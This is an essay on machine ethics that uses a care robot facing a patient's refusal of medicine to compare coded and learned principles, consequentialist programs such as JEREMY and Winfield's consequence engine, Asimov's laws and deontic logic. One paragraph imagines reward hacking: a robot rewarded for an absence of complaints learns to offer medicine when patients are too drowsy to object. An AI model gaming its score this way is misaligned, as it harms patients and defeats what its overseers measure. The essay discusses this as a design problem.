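# Can robots learn ethical principles, and what follows if they are coded with them?

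## What it means to give a robot an ethical principle

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could consider ethics when they make choices. Both computer scientists and philosophers work in the field, and they produce everything from essays on what a machine ought to do to working programs that select actions by an ethical rule. Robots that look after patients and older people are some of the clearest examples, because a simple errand in a care home can bring a person's health into conflict with her wishes.

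Suppose a robot brings a patient her medicine and she refuses it. She is a competent adult, meaning she can understand and weigh the decision herself. The robot can accept her refusal and leave, try again later, or call a nurse. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson programmed a robot for roughly this situation and described it in *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American in 2010. They used Nao, a humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. The robot could walk to the patient with the medicine, talk with her and e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor.

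Suppose an engineer with no interest in ethics builds the same robot and programs it to ask every ten minutes and alert a nurse at the third refusal. That engineer has decided that a competent adult can refuse for about twenty minutes before the robot tells a nurse. If the engineer removed the alert, the patient might miss an important dose without anyone knowing, so that design wouldn't be neutral either. Every setting gives some weight to her health and some to her wishes, whether or not the engineer thought about either.

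The Andersons hold that machines should not decide on their own where ethicists disagree. But declining to act is also a moral choice, as Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems. For example, a robot that shuts down when a patient first refuses has accepted the refusal. If it always refers the matter to a nurse instead, it has told a third party, and the Andersons themselves count notifying the overseer too soon as a violation of the patient's autonomy.

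Public opinion gives designers mixed guidance. *Ethics 4.0*, a 2023 study of this same dilemma, asked people who were not health professionals to judge a robot or a human facing a patient who refuses medication. They thought it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal, and they rated the agent who did so as warmer. But they rated the agent who put the patient's health first as more competent and more trustworthy.

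### Three questions that people run together

Whether a care home should use the robot depends on what people value, not just on how well the robot does the task. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (2015) takes the example of lifting a frail person out of bed. Someone who values being lifted as a moment of contact with a compassionate carer may reasonably refuse a robot, even one that lifts just as safely. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor makes the same point about decisions. Even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, she could justifiably prefer to choose it herself.

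Machine ethics proper is about what the robot should do once it is at the bedside. That question needs an answer even if everyone agrees that the robot is only a machine.

Whether a robot could be a moral agent is a separate question. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who defines a moral agent as one that has intentional mental states, chooses freely, deliberates about what it ought to do, and understands and correctly applies moral rules in standard cases. Himma thinks this requires consciousness. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, also cited in the survey, separate accountability from responsibility. On their account, an agent is accountable for an act if it is the source of the act and the act is open to moral assessment, but responsibility also requires the right intentional states. A robot could then be accountable for a missed dose without being responsible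 for it. Deciding how often the robot should ask does not require resolving this dispute.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical robot

Moor sorts machines by the role ethics plays in what they do. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions help or harm people, intentionally or not; even a digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety, built into its design, like the cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and uses them to work out what to do, including when they conflict. A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgements, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are Moor's main example.

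A machine can be more than one kind of ethical agent. A trolley that carries medicine in a locked drawer has an ethical impact, and the lock also makes it an implicit ethical agent. The robot with the timer is at most an implicit agent, because the engineer's choices shape its behaviour but nothing in its program represents the patient's wishes or welfare. Nao may be an explicit agent, because its program compares values for how far each action would satisfy or violate several duties. The nurse who answers the call is a full ethical agent.

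Whether Nao counts as an explicit agent depends on whose definition one uses. Tolmeijer and colleagues require only that ethical premises appear directly in a machine's programming or reasoning, and Nao easily meets that requirement. Moor requires sensitive judgements about a variety of situations, which a robot with one task and a handful of options probably can't make. In 2009 he thought that sophisticated robots of this kind existed only in fiction. Tolmeijer and colleagues also criticise Moor for never defining an agent, which leaves it open to dispute whether an autopilot is one. His four kinds of agent seem most useful as rough labels for where the ethics in a machine is located.

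Moor expects the objection that a machine without consciousness can't really do ethics. He answers that a chess program isn't conscious either, yet it plays well because it gets the right information and processes it well. The analogy works for choosing a move, but chess has an agreed test of success, and the case of the refused medicine does not. Moor partly concedes this when he proposes to judge an ethical robot mainly by the justifications it can give, since humans often disagree about the verdicts.

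A more practical objection is that care robots may not need any of this. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) observes that people already manage many dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where they operate. Lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors. A guard works when everyone agrees on what the blade must not touch, but it doesn't help with a refusal, where each of the robot's options has a drawback. Limiting where the robot operates does help, because if it works only with a nurse in the room, she can deal with the refusal. Hospitals already use robots much like this.

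### Independence, autonomy and the robots in use

Engineers call a robot autonomous when it works without step-by-step human control. According to *Developing a Cross-Device Platform for Robotic Systems in Nursing Care* (2026), the international standard ISO 8373:2021 defines a robotic system as one that performs physical tasks "autonomously or semi-autonomously". In medical ethics, autonomy refers to a person's ability to make their own informed and free decisions. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, separates the two senses and cites a European advisory group on ethics that considers "autonomy" a misnomer for machines because it implies self-awareness. It is clearer to use "independence" for robots and reserve "autonomy" for patients.

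Giving a robot more autonomy can leave a patient with less. A robot that returns to the bedside unprompted has more ways to wear a patient down than one that waits for instructions. But a robot's autonomy can also increase a person's, as Tamir notes, when the robot lets an older person keep living at home as she prefers.

Hospital robots in 2026 are independent mostly in how they find their way. In *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026), the manufacturer Relay Robotics explains that staff swipe a badge, load the locked bins and name a destination, and the robot then gets there by itself through lifts, secure doors and busy corridors. Moxi, which fetches medication, lab samples and linen, was working in 25 American hospitals in February 2026, according to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. Humanoid robots are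 less independent than they look. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, a September 2026 release, states that most of their current applications are specialised and often need a human to operate the robot remotely.

A waist-high robot in a care home in Jiangsu, in eastern China, may be the closest example in ordinary use to the medicine case. Chen's *Robôs cuidadores* (2026), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes how it gives alerts at medication times and notifies medical staff of unusual changes in heart rate or breathing. People then respond to the alerts. Critical care nurses interviewed for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026) accepted robots only under supervision and were particularly cautious about letting them administer medication.

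### Coded and learned principles

If designers want the robot itself to handle the refusal, they can write a principle into it or have it derive one from examples. The literature calls the first approach top-down, the second bottom-up, and a mixture of the two hybrid.

In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), the roboticist Alan Winfield describes how he and his colleagues gave a robot a coded rule adapted from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The robot simulated what was about to happen. If a second robot, standing in for a human, was heading for danger that the first could prevent, the first intervened. In some trials, it first warned the stand-in. If the stand-in replied that it had understood, the robot reclassified it as responsible and let it continue, which is a very simple coded version of accepting a competent person's refusal.

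As an example of a learned principle, the Andersons cite the philosopher Marcello Guarini's 2006 proposal to train a neural network on existing cases until it can identify acceptable decisions in similar ones. Such a system could learn to respect refusals from its examples, without anyone writing that rule into it.

Nao combines the two methods. The Andersons chose the three duties, which are to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of going without it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. A learning algorithm then used cases in which humans had already settled on the right decision to work out when one duty should give way to another. The resulting principle is that the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. The Andersons fixed this principle in the program,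 so Nao does not keep learning while in use. For each medicine, the overseer enters the greatest possible harm and benefit, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate when to remind the patient and when to send the e-mail.

Coded and learned principles can fail in different ways. Tolmeijer and colleagues credit coded principles with predictable behaviour, but warn that human knowledge is rarely precise enough to program directly, and that designers may lose or distort some of it when translating it into code. Someone has to specify, for instance, whether "maybe later" is a refusal. Learned principles need consistently labelled examples, and the machine may still learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those it trained on. A system trained only on clear-headed patients could treat a confused patient's refusal the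 same way as a clear-headed patient's.

### Theories and duties

Whichever method designers use, they need some account of what makes an action right. Such a general account is an ethical framework.

*Consequentialism* is the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures outcomes by total welfare. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill regarded this as a kind of arithmetic, adding up the pleasure of everyone affected and subtracting the displeasure. A utilitarian robot would estimate how much the missed dose would harm the patient's health, compare that with the distress further pestering would cause, and choose the action with the best outcome.

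*Deontology* is the view that duties or rights require some actions and forbid others, even when breaking them would have better results. Immanuel Kant's version includes a right not to be used merely as a means to someone else's end. Many deontologists hold that no gain in health can justify overriding a competent adult's refusal.

A *prima facie duty*, a term from the philosopher W. D. Ross, is a duty that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular case. For example, people should keep their promises, but should break a trivial promise if that would prevent serious harm. On this view, when the patient refuses, the duty to help her and the duty to respect her decision both apply, and it is difficult to say which is stronger in her case.

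*Principlism*, the approach of the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, applies this idea to medicine with four prima facie principles. Beneficence is the duty to promote another person's good, and non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Respect for autonomy is the duty to honour a person's informed and free decisions. Justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, and it applies even in this case because the nurse whom the robot calls has to leave another patient.

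Consequentialism and deontology are whole theories of right action, and either can include single duties such as beneficence and respect for autonomy. A consequentialist may honour a patient's refusal because patients tend to know their own interests and because people avoid carers who override refusals, whereas a deontologist honours it because the patient is owed that much. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that a system built on rule utilitarianism, which adopts whatever rules maximise welfare in the long run, could contain the same rules as a Kantian one. Both might include the same line of code to make the robot stop after a second refusal. If good evidence showed that a third attempt left patients better off overall, the rule utilitarian would have a reason to change that line, but the Kantian would not. Nearly all the consequentialist machines in the survey, however, apply the test of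 best outcome directly to each act rather than to general rules.

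## Consequentialism written as a program

A consequentialist program needs a list of actions, a forecast of what each would lead to, a value for each outcome, and a rule for adding the values up. The computer scientist Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, set out much the same list. He thought the forecast would be extremely difficult to program, but that the ethics lay in the scoring, which he wrote as a formula:

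$$\sum_i w_i p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is how well person $i$ fares in the outcome, and $w_i$ is how much that person counts. Utilitarianism gives everyone the same weight. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while an altruist gives himself 0. A designer who worries that an equally weighted sum could be unjust might give extra weight to people who are badly off. The formula also doesn't specify whom to include. When a patient refuses her medicine, for example, the sum could include her daughter, the nurse and the patient in the next bed.

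### JEREMY

Before the Andersons programmed Nao, they and the computer scientist Chris Armen wrote a utilitarian program called JEREMY, described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). The user types in each possible action and the name of each person it affects. For each person, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and one of three likelihoods: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone affected, and displays the action with the highest total. If two actions tie, it displays both.

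Suppose a nurse uses JEREMY to decide what the robot should do about the refused medicine. Accepting the refusal changes nothing for anyone. Trying again will very likely annoy the patient a little, but may greatly relieve her daughter, who is anxious for her to take the medicine. The figures below are invented.

| Action | Patient | Daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
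| Try again, if the daughter's relief is not very likely | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | +2 × 0.2 = +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Try again, if the daughter's relief is somewhat likely | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | +2 × 0.5 = +1.0 | +0.2 |

The robot accepts the patient's refusal with the lower estimate and tries again with the higher one. Nothing about the patient has changed, but the nurse's new guess about the daughter makes the daughter's relief outweigh the patient's refusal.

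The robot's decision changes at a likelihood of 0.4, and JEREMY has no setting between 0.2 and 0.5. If the nurse thinks the chance is 38 per cent, the exact total is −0.04 and the robot should accept. But the nearest setting is "somewhat likely" (0.5), which makes the robot try again. So Gips was only partly right that the ethics lies in the scoring, because rounding the forecast can also change the decision.

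JEREMY also takes a single estimate for each person. The patient may be annoyed tonight but glad next week that she took the medicine, and the nurse has to combine the two into one number. The program counts her refusal only as displeasure at being asked again, and does not represent the fact that the decision about her body is hers.

### A robot that makes its own forecasts

JEREMY relies on its user to forecast the consequences of actions, whereas Alan Winfield's robots forecast them using a built-in simulator that he calls a consequence engine. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the original experiments. A later version of the robot could warn a stand-in for a human and accept its reply.

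The experiment used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One, called A, had to cross an arena to a goal without entering a "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Another e-puck, H, stood in for a human. H could avoid obstacles but couldn't sense the hole, and drove straight towards it.

Every half second, the consequence engine simulated about 30 possible next moves for A, looking 10 seconds ahead, and estimated the danger of each to both robots. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a scale on which 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole. If A stands still or turns left, A scores 0 but H scores 10. If A goes straight on, both score 10. If A turns right, it bumps into H before H reaches the hole, and both score 4.

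A simple rule then picks the move. If H is equally safe whatever A does, A chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, A chooses the move that leaves H least unsafe, so here it turns right. The intercepting behaviour followed from the forecasts and the rule, without an explicit instruction to intercept people.

When A was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole every time. When Winfield and colleagues added H, A diverted H from the hole in every run and then continued to its goal. They don't give the number of runs for either trial, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

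In the third trial they added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that A rescued both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14. Winfield thought A clearly had time to save one even in the runs where it saved neither. The videos showed A starting towards one stand-in, turning towards the other, and losing too much time to reach either.

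Winfield calls this dithering. The engine scored the two rescues about equally and did not store its last choice, so every half second a small change in the positions could reverse the decision. When A succeeded, it was mostly because of chance differences in where and when the robots started. A tie is harmless in JEREMY, where the user can pick either action, but in a moving robot it can lead to a worse result than either choice would.

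The team could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. One reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Isaac Asimov had already made his later fictional robots break ties by choosing at random and then sticking to the choice. That would probably have saved one stand-in in most of the 14 failed runs. A care robot might need a similar rule. Without one, it could leave the bedside and return several times in a minute if its estimates hovered around the tipping point.

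In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper thought he could call the robot ethical in a limited sense, because it takes consequences into account and almost any plausible moral theory gives those some importance. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, is more critical. She objects that the programmers set the robot's preferences in advance, that it can handle only one kind of situation, and that it can't justify what it does, and she suggests that it may be only an implicit ethical agent.

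The experiments show that a machine can run the whole consequentialist procedure in real time. But the forecasting was easy because an external tracking system gave A the location of everything, a laptop ran the simulation, and the only harm was falling into a square. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) wrote that there were still no ethical robots in the real world and that he expected none for some years.

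### Why a designer might choose it

The best argument for a consequentialist machine is that it would apply the theory more faithfully than people do. Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of JEREMY could do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible action, whereas people tend to estimate and favour those they like. A tired nurse may give up sooner on a rude patient than on a pleasant one, but JEREMY would treat the two alike if she entered the same numbers for both.

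Impartiality is also less demanding for a robot than for a person. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams thought that if the man has to work out that morality permits him to save his wife, he has had "one thought too many". Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, considers this a powerful objection to utilitarianism for humans, who would have to set aside the attachments that make up their lives. He thinks the objection is much weaker for robots, since their makers can largely decide whether they have such attachments. *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* adds that people who don't have to make the decisions themselves have less reason to reject a theory because it is uncomfortable to apply.

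A consequentialist program also makes its trade-offs visible. In the worked case, a doctor who disagrees with the result can ask where the daughter's 0.5 came from. The engineer who set a timer to call the nurse after three refusals also made a trade-off, but the program does not show it.

Grau discusses an example from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot saves a man with a 45 per cent chance of survival and leaves a girl with an 11 per cent chance. The man is furious. On one reading, he thinks the robot miscalculated because the girl had more life ahead of her. Saving her would then have to be worth just over four times as much as saving him, and people can at least debate whether it is. Grau thinks it more likely that the man objects to any calculation, in which case better numbers would not resolve his objection.

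The other attraction is that the program can choose an action in situations its designers didn't foresee, as long as it can forecast the results. A list of rules may not cover a patient who refuses a tablet but asks for the same drug as a syrup, whereas a consequentialist robot can score giving the syrup like any other action. The choice may still turn out badly, as in the third rescue trial, where A chose an action every half second but often saved neither H nor H2.

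### One patient against several relatives

Anderson and colleagues built JEREMY and then abandoned the consequentialist theory behind it. They accepted that the theory was consistent and complete, but most ethicists think it conflicts with intuition because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Grau gives the example of a doctor who takes the organs of one lonely, healthy person to save five others.

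A care robot is unlikely to face either choice, but the same arithmetic applies to the patient who refuses her medicine. On the lower estimate, each relative's relief is not very likely and adds 0.4. If the patient has one daughter, trying again totals −0.4 and the robot leaves. If she has three anxious children, it totals +0.4 and the robot asks again, so her refusal counts for less as more people hope she will give in.

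A utilitarian can reply that this is the right answer, because being asked once more is a small annoyance and three people's peace of mind matters. That seems reasonable for a single extra request. It is harder to accept as a general policy, because the peace of mind of enough relatives could outweigh any burden on the person being asked.

Changing the weights helps only a little. If the patient counts double, trying again totals −0.4 with three children, so the robot accepts the refusal, but +0.4 with five, so it asks again. A designer could also use preference utilitarianism, which counts how far people get what they want rather than how pleased they feel. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* argues that this captures individual autonomy better, but concedes that it can still require someone to act against her own wishes for the sake of others. If the patient's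 refusal is a strong preference, going against it might score −2 instead of −1. That would outweigh one daughter whose relief is somewhat likely, but not two.

A stricter remedy is to rank people instead of adding up the outcomes for each of them. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) rebuilds the consequence engine this way. The program keeps only the actions that are best for whoever is ranked first, then chooses among those by what is best for whoever is ranked next. It ranks humans above robots. A care home could rank the patient above her relatives, and then her children's anxiety could not make the robot ask her again, however many children she had.

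But a strict ranking gives the patient's reaction too much weight. If the medicine treats an infection that could spread through the ward, the robot would still not ask her a second time if doing so would slightly annoy her, however many people fell ill. Designers who want her refusal to outweigh her relatives' hopes, but not the risk of an epidemic, have to decide how much harm to others should override it, because neither the sum nor the ranking specifies this.

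### Forecasts and measurements

Grau suggests that paternalism offends people largely because those who practise it often don't have the other person's best interests in mind. If so, a robot that knew what was best for the patient would have a better excuse for asking again, though that excuse would depend on the accuracy of its forecasts.

Sharkey doubts that a robot could foresee all the consequences of its actions, including how people will respond to them. Winfield's robot assumed, not quite correctly, that H would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. But the engine made a new forecast every half second, and its errors shrank as A got closer. A robot at a bedside can't correct its forecasts that quickly. If asking again makes the patient trust the staff less, nobody may find out for weeks.

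Consequentialists can answer that people also act on guesses, and that many consequentialists judge a choice by its expected results rather than its actual ones. Other theories require forecasts too, since a robot with a duty not to cause harm still has to predict which actions are harmful. Forecasting methods have also moved beyond straight-line predictions. *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (2024) describes a model that assigns people possible intentions towards objects the robot can see, turns those intentions into actions, and simulates them with and without the robot's intervention.

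Better simulation doesn't help if the robot has misread the situation. According to *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, the systems it reviews assume the robot already has the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. In the medicine case, the robot would need to know whether the patient is refusing, joking or half asleep.

Dennis and colleagues modelled the rescue on a grid of 25 squares, so that software could check every possible run. They proved that whenever the robot believed a particular human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall into the hole. They could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. A proof of this kind can establish that the robot chooses correctly given its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are true, for example that a patient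 who says "maybe later" will be annoyed if the robot asks again.

Even with a perfect forecast, a consequentialist program has to convert the predicted outcomes into numbers. Gips saw this as a tremendous problem, because nobody knows how to predict different people's happiness in a form that can be compared, let alone added. JEREMY measures the patient's annoyance and the daughter's worry in the same units only because its designers defined the scale that way. Winfield's robot avoids the difficulty by counting only physical danger. This works when the danger is a hole, but Sharkey points out that people can also suffer psychological trauma and emotional upset.

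People usually defend rough comparisons of welfare as unavoidable. A nurse who leaves one patient to help another has compared their needs without a unit of welfare, and five levels in a program don't imply much more precision. This defence is fair for a nurse, who can notice when the comparison has gone wrong, but a program may pursue a high score in ways that defeat the score's purpose, which AI researchers call reward hacking. For example, a robot that scores well when patients don't complain could learn to offer medicine when they are too drowsy to object. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) treats reward hacking as a form of the classic problems with utilitarianism, and suggests that constraints on what a machine may do could be a simpler remedy than a better measure.

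### How far ahead to look

Utilitarianism counts consequences however far in the future they occur, but a program has to stop predicting them at some point. Winfield and colleagues chose a limit of 10 seconds because their computing power was limited. Their simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate roughly 300 seconds in each half second. That was enough to test 30 possible moves for 10 seconds each, or only 15 moves for 20 seconds each.

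Looking ten seconds ahead was enough for a robot about to reach a hole, but in the medicine case the answer could depend on how far ahead the program looks. If it looks only as far as bedtime, it counts the patient's annoyance and almost none of the medicine's benefit, so it accepts the refusal. If it looks a week ahead, it may count a worsening infection and ask again. If it looks a year ahead, it might find that patients start to hide their symptoms when staff ignore their refusals, and it might then accept the refusal.

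One reply is to fit the time limit to the decision. The Andersons did something like this with Nao by having the overseer enter timings for each medicine. This works well for the effects of a drug but less well for trust, because a prescription gives no timings for it.

### Rules that earn their place by results

Many of these difficulties arise because the robot calculates consequences at the bedside. A care home could do the calculation in advance. It might compare several rules, such as "ask at most twice, then tell the nurse", over a year of refusals, and program the robot with whichever left people best off. The robot would then follow that rule without calculating consequences. Bentham didn't expect people to run through his calculation before every moral judgement.

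This answers some of the objections better than others. The robot no longer counts a patient's relatives, so a large family can't outweigh her refusal. It doesn't need to guess how one woman will feel tomorrow, because the home has learned from many patients how they felt afterwards, and a year is long enough for some of the effects on trust to appear. But the measurement problem remains, because the home still has to compare one person's annoyance with another's relief when it chooses the rule.

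The standard objection is that following any such rule will sometimes give a worse result than breaking it. Suppose the patient refuses twice because she misheard the name of the drug. A third request would clear up the mistake, but the rule requires the robot to stop. The home could add an exception for misunderstandings, then others for confusion and emergencies, until the robot was weighing each case again.

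It seems better for today's robots to follow the rule and leave exceptions to the nurse. A robot that has to guess whether the probability of a daughter's relief is 0.2 or 0.5 cannot judge when to break a rule based on a year of evidence. This argument would weaken if forecasts became much better.

Gips notes that utilitarians sometimes describe the rules of other moral systems as shortcuts for calculations that would take too long, a view that deontologists reject.

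## Deontology written as a program

Deontologists hold that deceiving a patient wrongs her, even if the lie would make her healthier, because it fails to respect her as someone who makes her own decisions. Rules such as "do not deceive patients" seem easier to program than forecasts of consequences, since a program already consists of instructions. But the term "rule-based" covers robots that would respond very differently to a patient who refuses her medicine and tells them to go away.

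An obedient robot does what an authorised person tells it, so it leaves unless the doctor has ordered it to stay. A robot with a fixed list of prohibitions checks whether the list forbids its next action, whoever ordered it. The list might forbid touching a patient who has said no but allow asking her forty times. A robot could also test its own plans against a general principle, such as Kant's universal law, which requires people to act only on principles that everyone could act on. Before hiding tablets in a patient's yoghurt, that robot would have to work out whether every carer could do the same.

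Obedience on its own isn't a moral theory, because orders can be cruel. A list of prohibitions can express a deontologist's conclusions, while a test like Kant's is meant to explain why those prohibitions belong on the list.

### Asimov's ranked laws

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics combine prohibitions with a duty to obey. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

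*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells the 1942 story in which Asimov introduced the laws and showed how they go wrong. A robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch fuel from a pool that is dangerous to it. It approaches to obey the order, retreats to protect itself, and ends up running in circles. Under a strict ranking it would have gone on to the fuel, since obedience outranks self-protection, but Asimov's robot can't settle the trade-off. It breaks out of the loop only when a human walks into danger and the First Law outweighs everything else. Winfield's robot dithered between two rescues for a similar reason.

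Sermanet and colleagues add that a robot that strictly follows the First Law may refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient.

The laws don't handle the refused medicine well either. If missing the dose would harm the patient, the First Law forbids the robot to do nothing, and her order to leave can't override it. But forcing the tablet on her would injure her, so the First Law forbids that too. If the medicine would only make her a little more comfortable, the robot should probably obey orders. But the doctor has ordered it to give the medicine and the patient has ordered it to leave, and the Second Law doesn't specify which order to follow.

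In *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, the legal scholar Evans (2023) compares Asimov's laws with the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics based on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Evans sees a close resemblance and reads the Second Law as a requirement to act with human consent. But by Evans's own account, American bioethics came to rank consent above beneficence, while Asimov ranked preventing harm above obedience. A hospital robot that followed Asimov's laws would therefore be more paternalistic than modern medical ethics allows.

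### The painkiller and the allergy

In *Ethical framework of assistive devices*, Mansouri, Goher and Hosseini (2017) illustrate deontology with a robot whose owner asks for a painkiller but is allergic to it. They say a duty-based robot must follow the rules and hand over the painkiller, whereas a consequentialist robot would have to find another way to relieve the pain.

To act as it does, the robot in this example needs a rule that people should get whatever they ask for. Deontologists don't generally recognise such a duty, let alone rank it above all others, so the robot is obedient rather than deontological. They do recognise a duty not to harm people, which Ross included in his list of prima facie duties. Even Asimov's laws would stop the robot, because they rank obeying orders below the ban on injuring people.

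The mistake probably comes from defining deontology as following rules without considering results. Deontologists deny that good results are enough to make an act right, but they still consider its effects. For example, a robot can't follow a rule against poisoning people without knowing what is poisonous to them.

Respecting a competent adult's choices does not require the robot to give its owner the painkiller. Respect for autonomy concerns informed decisions, and a person who asks for a drug that will make them ill has probably forgotten the allergy or never knew of it. The robot should tell them. If they still insist, it can decline, because the right to refuse treatment does not oblige anyone else to supply a dangerous one. The same deontologist can therefore withhold the painkiller from one patient and accept another's refusal of medicine.

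Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists who don't consult a philosopher may implement a faulty interpretation of an ethical theory. A programmer who relied on the painkiller example could build a dangerous robot and wrongly attribute the danger to Kant's theory.

### A logic of obligation

To reason about duties, a program needs a precise way to represent "must" and "may". Deontic logic provides one. In its standard form, $\bigcirc p$ means that $p$ ought to be the case. Something is forbidden if its opposite ought to be the case, and permitted if it is not forbidden. One axiom states that two opposites can't both be obligatory:

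$$\bigcirc p \rightarrow \neg\bigcirc\neg p$$

Another rule lets the program infer new duties from existing ones. If it ought to be the case that $p$ implies $q$, and $p$ ought to be the case, then $q$ ought to be the case too.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible under a code chosen by humans. The code is written in deontic logic, which, despite its name, can express utilitarian and Kantian codes, or a mixture of the two. Bringsjord and colleagues suggested that a hospital could use a utilitarian code for doses of painkillers and a deontological one for mercy killing.

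The standard logic can express that a patient ought to get her medicine, but not who ought to bring it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a version that can express what a particular robot ought to bring about. They illustrated it with two robots working overnight in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. It could switch off the life support so that her organs could save five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money.

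The best outcome is that neither robot does this. Delaying the painkiller alone is bad, ending the life support alone is worse, and doing both is worst. Bringsjord and colleagues then compare four codes, J, J\*, O and O\*.

| Code | Life support | Painkiller | Can the program prove that the best outcome will follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | The first robot must end it | No rule | No |
| J\* | The first robot must end it | The second robot must delay it | No |
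| O | No rule | The second robot must not delay it | No |
| O\* | The first robot must not end it | The second robot must not delay it | Yes |

For each code, the program assumes that the robots will do what they ought to do and searches for a proof that the best outcome follows. It finds one only for O\*. The failure of O is the most useful result. O's single rule is humane, but the code has no rule about life support, so it doesn't guarantee that the first patient will live. A designer could easily miss a gap like this in a code with hundreds of rules.

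Humans ranked the outcomes, so the proof doesn't show that O\* is ethically right. A hospital that ranked five transplants above one patient's life could use the same method to select a different code.

Others have since reworked the method. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) translated the hospital example into standard deontic logic, and *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) used an automatic theorem prover to show that a particular code, when in force, guarantees a desired outcome.

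A harder problem arises when somebody has already broken a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues describe a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm about a surgeon called Jones:

- Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation.
- It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to.
- If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
- He doesn't perform it.

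These statements could all be true of a real hospital. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The axiom about opposites rules this out, so the program contains a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. A robot could then "prove" that any action was permissible. Some deontic logics avoid the problem, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt them. A care robot would need such a logic, because it will often have to act after a person has failed to do something, such as when a nurse hasn't answered its call.

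### Whether every carer could do the same

The logic can check whether an action fits a code, but it can't determine which rules the code should contain. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, try to derive them with a version of Kant's test. They start from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action follows a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". If the reasons justify the action for one person, they must justify it for everyone to whom they apply. A plan therefore passes only if the person can rationally believe that it would still be possible to carry it out, with the same reasons still applying, if everyone with those reasons did the same. Hooker and Kim write this as:

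$$\Diamond P\big(C(a) \wedge A(a) \wedge \forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow A(x))\big)$$

Here $C(a)$ means that the reasons apply to person $a$, and $A(a)$ means that $a$ performs the action. The part beginning $\forall x$ means that everyone follows the plan. $P$ means that all this is physically possible, and $\Diamond$ means that $a$ can rationally believe that it is.

Suppose the robot tells the patient that her tablet is a vitamin. Its plan is to lie about a medicine whenever a patient needs that medicine, would refuse it if she knew what it was, and will believe the lie. If every carer followed this plan, patients would stop believing what carers told them about tablets and the lie would no longer work, so the plan fails the test.

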